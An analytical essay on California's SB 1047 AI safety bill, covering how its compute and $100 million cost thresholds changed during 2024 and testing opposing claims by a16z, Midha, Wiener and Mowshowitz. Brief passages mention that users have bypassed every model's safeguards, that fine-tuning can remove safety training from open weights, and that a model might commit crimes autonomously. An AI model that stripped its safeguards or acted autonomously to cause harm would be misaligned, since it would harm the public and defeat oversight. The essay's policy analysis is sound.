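# Anjney Midha and the supporters of SB 1047: would the bill's compute threshold have covered startups?

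## What SB 1047 covered, February to June 2024

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The state Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to Tech Policy Press, and sent it to the Assembly, which amended it several times. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

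Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, opposed the bill. Anjney Midha, then a general partner there, argued in June 2024 that the bill's compute threshold would soon cover startups. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, supported the bill and replied that critics such as Midha had misread it. Much of their disagreement depends on when each statement was made, because the bill's definition of a covered model changed twice in June 2024 alone.

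### What a covered developer had to do

The duties applied to developers of "covered models", meaning models above the size limit. They were meant to prevent "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; damage on that scale from a model committing crimes on its own; and other threats of comparable severity.

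As it stood on 5 June, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed many of its duties on developers before training began. A developer had to protect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) against theft, be able to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name the tests that would show the model lacked hazardous capabilities, explain how those tests allowed for later modification by outsiders, and set out the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not train the model.

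Once training ended, the developer had to test the model's capabilities under the protocol and put safeguards in place before release. Each year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The developer had to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

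### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

The bill defined size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech points out. The blog also gives the bill's threshold as operations "per second", a common mistake that confuses a total with a speed. The bill used speed in a separate rule, which required companies that rented out computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second to check on their largest customers. A cluster of exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at full capacity. Real training runs would take longer because they use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity.

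An outsider can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers that developers sometimes publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation but counts only the active parameters in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token.

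*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta reports and is 38 percent of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold with a model of the same size. Small models use much less compute. *UberWeb* estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10^24 operations, about a sixtieth of the threshold, even though it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

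*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Five weeks later, Meta published its Llama 3 paper. The threshold was 2.6 times the compute Meta reported for its largest model, which had used almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2 model. Opponents therefore had reason to expect that someone would cross the threshold soon, but the company approaching it was Meta, which was not a startup.

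### How the definition of a covered model changed

In February the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", wording that a summary on JD Supra reproduces. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the version of 20 March, explains in a footnote that the words "in 2024" had survived an earlier redraft by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them from the 10^26 test. According to the same analysis, a model trained with less compute could also be covered if it performed about as well on common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

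The second test, the equivalence clause in the California Legislature's text of 8 April, covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Performance was to be judged on the benchmarks developers usually used to measure the overall ability of the leading models. The choice of a fixed year was deliberate. Training methods improve, so each year a developer can reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed halves every year. Then a model trained in 2027 with only 1.25 × 10^25 operations would match a 10^26 model of 2024, and the bill would cover it. In practice, the threshold would have fallen each year, and the price of reaching it would have fallen faster.

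The clause was also hard to apply. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Assembly committee that models trained with more than 10^26 operations did not yet publicly exist. A developer would therefore have had to compare its own model's scores with the likely scores of a model that nobody outside the leading companies could test.

Wiener removed the clause on 5 June 2024, in changes that LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* records as "author's amendments". The California Legislature's text of that date shows the clause among the deleted words and the cost condition in its place. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, which lists every version by date, has nothing between that text and the one of 16 May, so the clause was still in the bill when the Senate voted on 21 May. People who warned about the clause in May were therefore describing the bill correctly, but anyone who relied on it after 5 June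 was describing an outdated version.

The Assembly committee then made its own changes, which appeared in the 20 June version. It kept the $100 million condition but changed the date used to price the compute. It also added a rule for models made by very heavy fine-tuning (further training) of an existing covered model, and allowed the Frontier Model Division to reset the compute threshold starting in 2027.

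| Version | Compute threshold | Smaller models with equal performance | Cost threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Covered | None |
| 8 April to 16 May | 10^26 operations | Covered | None |
| 5 June | 10^26 operations | Not covered | Over $100 million, at prices at the time of training |
| 20 June | 10^26 operations until 2027, then set by the Division | Not covered | Over $100 million, at prices at the start of training |

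The committee wanted the compute threshold to be adjustable because it thought 10^26 operations might prove too high or too low. A 10^25 model might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and the European Union had already set its own threshold at 10^25. Or 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, and testing them all would overwhelm the new Division. If the Division issued no regulation, the threshold stayed at 10^26.

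### What the $100 million measured

From 5 June, the bill covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes Wiener as saying the bill was aimed at "the well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models".

The committee's wording based the cost of compute on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The law firm Orrick (2024) quotes the same formula in a summary from mid-July. The formula excluded salaries and the cost of buying data. It applied regardless of what the developer had paid, so a company that owned its chips, or a startup training on donated or discounted cloud credits, would have had to price the run as if it had rented the compute at the market rate. The dollar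 figure was to rise with inflation from 2026.

Because the bill fixed the price at the start of training, a developer could know before a run whether the bill would apply. Mowshowitz noted that this gave a slightly higher figure than using prices during training, since prices tend to fall, and thought the Division should publish official market prices so that developers wouldn't have to guess.

The two thresholds are equivalent when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. Above that price, the compute threshold determines who is covered, because any run past 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. Below it, the cost threshold does. At fifty cents, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and falls outside the bill, so a developer would have to pass 2 × 10^26 before any duty applied. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations and the effective compute limit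 rises, which is the opposite of what the equivalence clause would have done.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treated this as a possible gap. If models trained with 10^26 operations became cheap and proved dangerous, it wrote, the Legislature might have to revisit the cost threshold, because the Division could not change it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his June 2024 newsletter *AI #69*, saw the same feature as a guarantee against overreach. He argued that even if the Division lowered the compute threshold to a hundred operations, it would soon make no difference, since the $100 million threshold would still protect everyone below it. Only raising the compute threshold could matter. He thought the bill might be cleaner without a compute figure.

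The cost threshold applied to the cost of a training run, regardless of the company's size. A startup that raised $300 million and spent $110 million of it on compute for one model would have been covered if the run also passed 10^26 operations, while a far richer company training a $90 million model would not.

### The limited duty exemption

Until the June committee hearing, the bill also let developers exempt large models that posed little danger. The April 8 text still required a developer to determine, before training, whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, a finding the bill called a "positive safety determination". The April 16 text changed "require" to "authorize", making the determination optional. By June the provision was called the limited duty exemption.

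A developer could claim it by giving "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. The bill spelled out that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. The most practical route was comparison. If the planned model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than an existing model that was plainly harmless, or than one already exempt, and would be no more capable in general, the developer could certify as much and skip most of the duties. A developer that got this wrong in good faith stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. (The 5 June amendments left a loose end here. The exemption still referred to benchmarks in the definition of a covered model, but the only mention of benchmarks there had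 been in the equivalence clause.)

The California Chamber of Commerce called the provision a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer could not know whether a model was safe without training it, and could not train it without first determining that it was safe. The first claim is fair for any model at the frontier, where there is nothing weaker to compare it with. The second is wrong because the bill made the exemption optional (a developer "may" seek it). A developer that did not seek it could still train the model under the safety protocol and the other duties, and could qualify afterwards based on its test results.

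The committee quoted the Chamber's complaint and removed the exemption. It also reasoned that, because the bill assumed models above a certain size are inherently risky, exempting some of them made little sense. Mowshowitz wrote that the Chamber had asked for the removal. In the passage quoted in the committee's analysis, the Chamber objected to the timing of the determination but did not ask for the exemption to be removed.

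Mowshowitz thought the committee had removed an option that could only help developers. Companies at the frontier had little use for it, since they could hardly claim that their models were weaker than something known to be safe. The change hurt companies spending more than $100 million on a model that would still trail the leaders. Under the old text, they could have said so and faced trivial costs. Under the new text, they would have to write the protocol, do the assessments and, from 2028, pay for an outside audit.

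He thought the loss would have been "quite bad" without the cost threshold and was tolerable with it. He argued that compliance would be cheap next to a $100 million computing bill, and that a developer far behind the frontier could write a short protocol explaining that its model was obviously not dangerous. That is plausible for his example, a model a thousand times smaller than the best. But once the best models passed 10^27 or 10^28 operations, a well-funded startup trying to catch up might be using only a few times less compute, and would find it harder to keep its protocol short.

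## Midha's argument about the compute threshold and Mowshowitz's answers, June 2024

On 6 June 2024, the day after Wiener deleted the equivalence clause and added the $100 million condition, a16z released a podcast episode about the bill. On the episode's page, *California’s Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Midha and Derrick Harris, an editor at the firm, called it the tip of an iceberg of more than 600 pieces of AI legislation in the United States and urged people to read the bill. An edited version of their conversation, published on 19 June, contains the argument that Midha's critics had to answer.

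Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, correctly defined training FLOPs as the number of operations used to train a model. He compared them to the steel in a car, which gives some idea of the car's size but little idea of what it can do. He argued that because algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, developers would soon need far fewer operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. He concluded that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" than the tech giants' largest ones, and that startups and small developers would suffer.

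The interviewer asked whether the new dollar figure had made the compute threshold obsolete. Midha replied that the dollar figure had the same flaws, because it still regulated models instead of what people did with them, and nobody had settled what counted as a training cost. He said large companies could use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape the definitions, which small companies could not afford to do. He called this "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control. He expected most startups to move to friendlier states or countries.

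### Better algorithms, bigger runs and cheaper computing

The Assembly committee shared Midha's premise but worried that the threshold would come to cover too little. It was right that coverage would shrink, as Midha's own analogy shows. Suppose a law covers vehicles containing more than ten tons of steel. If engineers learn to build the same truck with six tons, the law no longer applies to it. Likewise, if a developer needs only 3 × 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, the new model falls below a fixed threshold of 10^26.

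People also disagreed about how fast algorithms were improving. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, argued that if models as good as GPT-4 had become ten times cheaper to train, many more companies would have one. Mowshowitz reports this argument in *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, an issue of his newsletter from the days after the 5 June amendments. He doubts it, because other labs might be much less efficient than OpenAI. If Hendrycks was right, Midha's small models would take longer to catch up and to drop below the threshold.

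Midha's conclusion follows if the law also covers smaller models that perform as well, as the bill did until 5 June. Mowshowitz had described the early version that way in May, writing in his *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* that developers had nothing to do if their model stayed under 10^26 operations and was not expected to match the best models of 2024. Under that test, a startup building an ordinary model in 2028 might have had to comply, or at least claim an exemption. Midha may still have had this version in mind, since he objected to tying the rules to "some fixed FLOP count or equivalent today", although the bill had dropped its test for equivalent performance by then.

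The growth of training runs is a better reason to expect a fixed threshold to cover more companies. Meta's jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 shows how fast the largest runs were growing. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can also afford larger runs. Some startups would eventually have crossed 10^26 operations, and a compute threshold alone would have covered them. The $100 million condition addressed this danger.

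Suppose, for example, that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, a reasonable figure for the leading chips of 2024, and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. At that price, every run above the compute threshold also exceeds the $100 million cost threshold. If the chip rented for less than about $1.44 an hour, some runs above the compute threshold would cost less than $100 million and be exempt.

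| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | What $100 million buys | Size above which the bill applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

(A chip twice as fast at the same rent has the same effect as halving the price.)

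A startup with $10 million to spend on compute could buy 7.2 × 10^24 operations at $2 an hour, about a fourteenth of the compute threshold. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same $10 million will buy 10^26 operations in about seven and a half years. From then on, the bill would cover the startup if compute were the only test. But the cost condition that Wiener had added the day before the podcast came out would exempt it, because the run would still cost only a tenth of the limit.

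Charles Foster had alerted Mowshowitz to the amendments. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Foster immediately pointed out that the effective threshold would now rise as computing got cheaper.

Before an international AI summit in Seoul in May, a think tank called ICFG proposed a threshold that would behave as Midha feared. It asked governments to regulate models trained with 10^25 operations or more, and to lower that number over time as algorithms and hardware improved. In *AI #70*, Mowshowitz contrasted this with SB 1047, where the $100 million minimum meant that the threshold would soon rise.

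None of this protected a startup that spent as much as a large company. In the same week as Midha's Q&A, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence, a company with a small team and no plans to sell anything until it had built a superintelligent system. His cofounder Daniel Gross, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #69*, said that raising capital would not be one of its problems. A company like that could easily exceed both thresholds. Midha was right that the bill could cover such startups, but wrong to extend the claim to small developers.

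### The Macintosh G4

The interviewer in the Q&A said that Apple's Macintosh G4 from the 1990s had enough computing power that it would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. Midha called this "a great historical example" of how quickly rules about technology go out of date.

The comparison confuses a speed with a total. The interviewer had made the same mistake earlier, asking about a threshold of 10^26 operations "per second", and Midha had replied with the correct definition. The G4 could perform roughly a billion operations per second, so 10^26 operations would take it about 3.2 billion years. The bill's one rule based on speed concerned rented clusters, and the G4 was a hundred billion times too slow to meet that threshold.

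The comparison probably goes back to 1999, when Apple advertised the G4 as a personal computer so fast that the U.S. government classed it as a weapon. Export rules at the time limited the speed of computers, and ordinary desktop machines caught up with the limit. This is a fair warning about fixed numbers in law, but it applies to a training threshold only if ordinary developers come to make runs of 10^26 operations. The bill already addressed that case with its dollar figure, which tracks the price of computing.

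### What counts as a training cost

Midha thought the $100 million condition did not make clear which costs counted. He asked whether it included data purchases, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs and the human feedback that developers use to adjust a model's behavior. He also asked whether a company that fine-tuned someone else's model had to count the cost of the original.

Most of these questions had answers in the bill's text. The cost formula counted only compute, so it left out data purchases, salaries and payments to people who rate a model's answers, though the computing for that stage of training might count. Fine-tuned models had a separate rule. The bill did not specify how to treat earlier runs, and a developer that had abandoned two attempts before a successful third could reasonably have asked about them. Midha also said that the bill would force startups and academics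 to supply legal definitions of these costs, but it required developers only to make a reasonable estimate of the market price of computing.

That price was the weak point. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, wrote after the 5 June amendments that the bill was now more complex and arguably harder to comply with. Mowshowitz replied that anyone who had complied with the old version would comply with the new one, but he conceded that the situation was "currently a mess" for developers who wanted to know exactly where the line was. He partly blamed the critics, whose complaints about the "little guy" had, in his view, forced the bill to use an "ugly metric" that relied on dollars where it shouldn't. He wanted the official prices he proposed to serve as a safe harbor, protecting developers who relied on them from penalties.

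In the worked example, if cloud companies charge from $1.20 to $2.50 for the same chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs between $83 million and $174 million, so its developer cannot be sure which side of the $100 million line it is on. Large customers often negotiate discounts, which makes an average market price hard to establish from outside. But a developer that uses a tenth as much compute spends less than $20 million at either price. Only companies with close to $100 million to spend on a single model would therefore have needed a lawyer to work out whether the bill covered them.

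### The power to change the thresholds

Midha's charge of regulatory capture was partly about who would later write the definitions. The committee's June amendments let the Frontier Model Division reset the compute threshold from 2027 and placed the division under a new Board of Frontier Models. In Mowshowitz's summary, the board would have one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, one from academia, and two chosen by the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee.

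Mowshowitz answered that lowering the compute threshold would change nothing while the $100 million condition stood. This was slightly too strong at 2024 prices. With chips at $2 an hour, removing the compute threshold would have extended the bill to runs between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz allowed for this by saying that the two thresholds would become the same "very quickly". The Division could not act before 2027, so prices had more than two years to fall. Even if prices had not fallen, the additional developers would all have been spending over $100 million on a single run.

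Mowshowitz saw one exception, a separate compute limit that the amendments also let the Division change. It determined how much fine-tuning would turn someone else's covered model into a new covered model. He accepted that a regulator could set this limit too high or too low, since its purpose was to assign responsibility to the right company.

Ball's objection to the Division was harder to answer than Midha's because it did not depend on misreading a threshold. Mowshowitz called it the best criticism of the June changes he had seen. As Mowshowitz describes it, Ball assumed that people would capture every new power in the bill and use it to extract money or tighten the rules. For example, they might lower the compute thresholds, or license so few auditors that the auditors could charge whatever they liked. Ball also argued against creating a new agency at all, citing public choice theory,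 the branch of economics that treats officials as people with their own interests. Mowshowitz thought this argument would count against a regulator for any technology with broadly positive uses.

Mowshowitz conceded more about the audits. He agreed that a restricted supply of auditors could become a problem, and he set up a prediction market on what an audit would cost. He guessed that the price would be small compared with $100 million of compute, because an auditor would only have to check that a company had followed its own safety plan, which ordinary audit firms could do. This was a forecast of how the Division would behave, which the text of the bill could not settle. The dollar condition limited which companies a hostile regulator could reach, but not how much trouble the regulator could cause them.

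Some supporters of the bill shared part of this worry. In Cognitive Revolution's August podcast episode, *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, the host said he would sign the bill if he were governor. But he recalled that earlier revisions had seemed to give the frontier model board too much power, and that he had been inclined to withdraw his support then.

The claim that large companies stood to gain was weaker. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. So did TechNet, an industry group that the AI developer Anthropic had recently joined, as a comment under *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?* points out. This opposition makes it unlikely that the big developers wanted the bill to hurt startups, but it does not rule out regulatory capture in the long run, because companies sometimes oppose a regulator and later learn to use it.

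Mowshowitz also complained that critics were making incompatible objections. He said he had seen people object that the Division could set the limit for fine-tuned models too high, that it could set it too low, and that the number was inflexible. Hendrycks had posted a more general version of this complaint, describing a "PR playbook" for opposing any AI law. If a law sets a flexible standard, he wrote, opponents call it too vague to comply with. If it sets a clear number such as 10^26, they call it too specific and soon out of date. If it lets regulators update the number, they call that authoritarian and warn of regulatory capture.

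All three complaints appear in Midha's Q&A in some form. He called the definitions of hazardous capabilities vague, the compute threshold a fixed number that would go out of date, and the whole bill regulatory capture. But he aimed them at different parts of the bill, and a law can be vague in one place and rigid in another. Mowshowitz accepted that each complaint can be right some of the time, but he saw critics' loud insistence on all of them as a sign of bad faith. Bad faith may explain some of the opposition, but it has no bearing on whether 10^26 was a good threshold.

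### Regulating misuse instead of models

Midha objected to regulating models of any size, so a better threshold would not have won him over. "There should be zero liability at the model layer," he said. He wanted lawmakers to target malicious users and specific high-risk applications, not models or computing infrastructure. He also wanted the government to invest in defensive AI for the military and law enforcement, and to promote open-source development with American allies.

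Midha described AI models as neutral tools, no different from databases. He said attackers could use them to work faster and on a larger scale, but the methods were the old ones: targeted phishing emails, deepfakes and misinformation. He thought it highly unlikely that a model would go rogue and build weapons of mass destruction by itself.

Midha's examples were mostly harms that the bill left to other laws, since an ordinary phishing campaign or deepfake falls far short of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. One of the bill's critical harms was damage from a model committing crimes on its own, and in that case a law against malicious users would leave nobody to prosecute. After an attack with a biological weapon there would be someone to prosecute, but people would already have died unless the defenses Midha wanted to fund had stopped it. His proposal therefore depends heavily on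 his view that such events are improbable, and the size of the threshold has no bearing on how probable they are.

Mowshowitz thought that regulating only applications would fail. But he accepted that people who would rather deal with problems after they occur had a good reason to oppose the bill, and he asked them to state it openly. He objected instead to critics who said the bill would burden developers it had just exempted.

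## The letters between Wiener and a16z on startups, fine-tuning and open source, July and August 2024

On 1 July 2024, about a week after the venture capital firm a16z published an open letter against the bill, Wiener (2024), who wrote the bill, replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He listed claims he considered false and complained that neither a16z nor Y Combinator, a startup incubator that also opposed the bill, had sent him a detailed proposal. Fortune (2024) quotes him soon afterwards on the quarrel between AI safety experts and investors: "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is". On 2 August, a16z replied in a letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

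Both men appealed to the bill's wording, so reading it can settle much of their argument. When Ramaswamy wrote, the current version was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July. Its definitions of a developer, a derivative and a shutdown came from the Assembly committee's June amendments, so they were also in the bill when Wiener wrote.

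### What each side meant by a startup

Wiener wrote that the bill's duties applied to developers whose models cost over $100 million to train, which he took to mean "only large labs, not startups". Ramaswamy called the figure "largely meaningless". He wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it, and that many, including several a16z had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

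Wiener and Ramaswamy meant different things by "startup". Wiener counted any company that spent $100 million on training a model as a large lab, however young it was, so his claim that the bill spared startups was true by definition. Ramaswamy meant a young company funded by investors, however much it had raised. The bill did not use either definition or set any test of a company's age, staff or revenue, and Ramaswamy was right that it had no exemption for startups.

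His evidence was about money raised, but the bill counted only the cost of computing for one model. A company that raises $150 million also has to pay salaries, buy data and run experiments that fail. Ramaswamy noted that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on compute. If "most" means 60 percent, this company has $90 million for compute and stays under the bill's $100 million limit even if it spends all of that on a single run. If it spends half its compute budget on its largest model, it has to raise more than $330 million before the bill applies.

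Another passage in Andreessen Horowitz's letter makes it hard to believe that early-stage startups "routinely" spent over $100 million on computing for one model. Ramaswamy counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. On the June cost assumptions, a run of that size costs about $42 million, so if startups had routinely spent over $100 million, the list should have included many of their models. The list relied on published data and estimates and could have missed one or two secret models, but it is unlikely to have missed a common practice.

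Ramaswamy had better grounds to expect that the bill would soon cover its first models. He cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, growth at that rate passes 10^26 operations in about eight months. But he also argued that the bill would soon cover many startups because of Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing. Cheaper computing lets developers use more compute before they reach a threshold set in dollars. He also compared the thresholds to export controls of the 1990s that would apply to today's smartphones. Like the Macintosh G4 comparison, this confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations used to train a model.

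Wiener and Ramaswamy also disagreed about whether companies could escape the bill by leaving California, as Midha expected startups to do. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Ramaswamy answered that the bill contained no such condition. He was right about the wording, which defined a developer by what it trained and did not mention doing business in California. He argued that courts would therefore presume the law applied only within the state, so developers could avoid it by moving. He also argued that it burdened commerce between the states so heavily that it was unconstitutional. The first argument weakens the second, because a law that developers can avoid by leaving California burdens other states less.

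Ramaswamy argued that companies would leave California, citing Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states, and tech job losses in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. These examples all predate Wiener's introduction of the bill. They show that companies sometimes leave California, but are little evidence that a duty to test a $100 million model would make them do so.

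### Who was responsible for a modified model

Wiener wrote more than once that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Ramaswamy objected that it also covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and set no minimum for covered model derivatives. He concluded that in practice the law would cover "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way", including startups that build on open models.

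Under the California Legislature's text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. If it used less compute, the result was a derivative, and the duties stayed with whoever trained the original.

| What a company did | What the result was in July 2024 | Who owed the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Copied a covered model unchanged | Derivative | Original developer |
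| Combined it with other software | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuned it with less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | The company that fine-tuned it |

Ramaswamy was therefore right that a derivative had no minimum size, but wrong about the consequences. The safety duties applied to a "developer", defined as someone who "performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning above the threshold. A startup that downloaded a covered model, connected it to its own product and spent $50,000 on fine-tuning was not a developer and owed none of those duties. The company that had trained the original model had to consider what such startups might do.

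a16z had the stronger argument on cost, because in July the bill's fine-tuning clause had no dollar figure of its own. Wiener knew this, since elsewhere in his letter he wrote that to be covered, a developer had to spend $100 million on training or "use massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model". His shorter statements left out the fine-tuning condition.

The amounts were indeed massive. The $42 million of fine-tuning would come on top of the $100 million or more already spent on the original model. To fine-tune a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with 3 × 10^25 operations, a company would have to train it on about 12 trillion more tokens, roughly four-fifths as many as Meta used to make it. Startups that adapt a model to legal documents or customer service do not train on this scale.

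Still, the missing dollar figure would have mattered more each year. If the price of computing halves every two years, fine-tuning that costs $42 million would cost about $5 million six years later. Midha's argument about cheaper computing holds for fine-tuning, though not for the main definition, because a fixed number of operations would have become affordable to smaller companies. But the Frontier Model Division could have raised that number from 2027, and the Legislature added a $10 million minimum in August.

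The clause Ramaswamy quoted concerned fine-tuning a model that was already covered. According to Wiener, no publicly released model was covered, so the clause applied to no known model when Ramaswamy wrote. He said that at least three existing models exceeded "this threshold" and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. But Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained those three models from scratch, so they were not examples of fine-tuning.

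The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had found a more serious problem with the same number: a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. OpenAI said that its models began to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that takes about 5 × 10^17 operations and costs less than a dollar at $2 a chip-hour. The bill's threshold was 3 × 10^25, about sixty million times higher and nearly a third of the compute used to train the smallest covered model. The original developer was responsible for every modification up to that threshold, and the committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible."

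The committee's amendments also replaced an earlier rule that had set the threshold for fine-tuning at 25 percent of the compute used to train the original model. With a fixed number, responsibility would have passed from the original developer to the company doing the fine-tuning at a smaller share of the original compute as models grew. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, that share would have been 3 percent instead of 25.

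### Shutting down a model that others have downloaded

Midha feared that developers who released open models would have to answer for what other people did to those models. Much of the public argument about this concerned the requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown", since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes this objection from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. The group warned that developers would need a control to halt "the model and all derivative models". It was describing an earlier version of the bill, which still covered smaller models of similar performance.

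Wiener answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models "within the control of the developer" and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". Ramaswamy thought the amended text applied that limit only to derivatives, so the duty still covered the original covered model whether or not the developer controlled it.

The California Legislature's July text defined a full shutdown as stopping "the training of a covered model", "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". As Ramaswamy said, only the last item mentions control. But the definition of a derivative began with "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A startup that downloads a model's weights has an unmodified copy, so its copy is a derivative that the original developer does not control, and the shutdown duty does not apply to it. Ramaswamy quoted a different line of that definition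 and did not address this one.

The text therefore supports Wiener, though it was not entirely clear. A downloaded copy is also, in the ordinary sense, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a determined lawyer could have argued that it was "a covered model" as well as a derivative. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because the condition about control would then have had no effect on unmodified copies, the first kind of derivative listed. In the final version, the California Legislature removed the doubt by changing the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

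Ramaswamy also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they can a backdoor in encryption. He thought every developer would have to build one, since nobody could know before training whether the bill would cover a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had changed the definition so that developers could build the shutdown into "hardware used to train or run a model, rather than the model itself". A shutdown built into a company's own servers adds no weakness to the model. A developer planning to use 69 million chip-hours would also know before training that the bill would cover its model.

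Somebody else might have shut down a downloaded model in one case. The bill required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to be able to stop a customer from training or running models if that customer was using enough compute to train a covered model. A startup running an open model on a few rented servers would have used far too little compute for this rule to apply.

Wiener's answer about shutdown did not address the rest of Midha's fear, which had a firmer basis in the bill's text. Before releasing a model, a developer had to put "reasonable safeguards" in place to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. The bill also barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that either could cause or enable such harm. Both requirements applied whether or not the developer would control the model or its derivatives after release. Someone who published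 a model's weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers could do with up to 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, and could not have taken the model back if the safeguards failed.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #71*, accepted that consequence. He wrote that releasing an open-weight model also releases whatever people can make from it with a reasonable amount of fine-tuning, including a version with its safety training removed. He wanted testers to treat closed models in much the same way, bypassing the safeguards before measuring what the model could do, because users had bypassed the safeguards of every model so far. This is a good reason to test for modifications, but the burden is still unequal because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard or withdraw the model after release.

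This burden would have fallen on the few companies able to train and release a covered model. Startups would have been affected indirectly if, for example, Meta had decided it could not lawfully publish its next model. Ramaswamy raised another indirect risk, that businesses could suddenly lose a model they relied on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. The July text allowed such an order only if the model had caused injury, death, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

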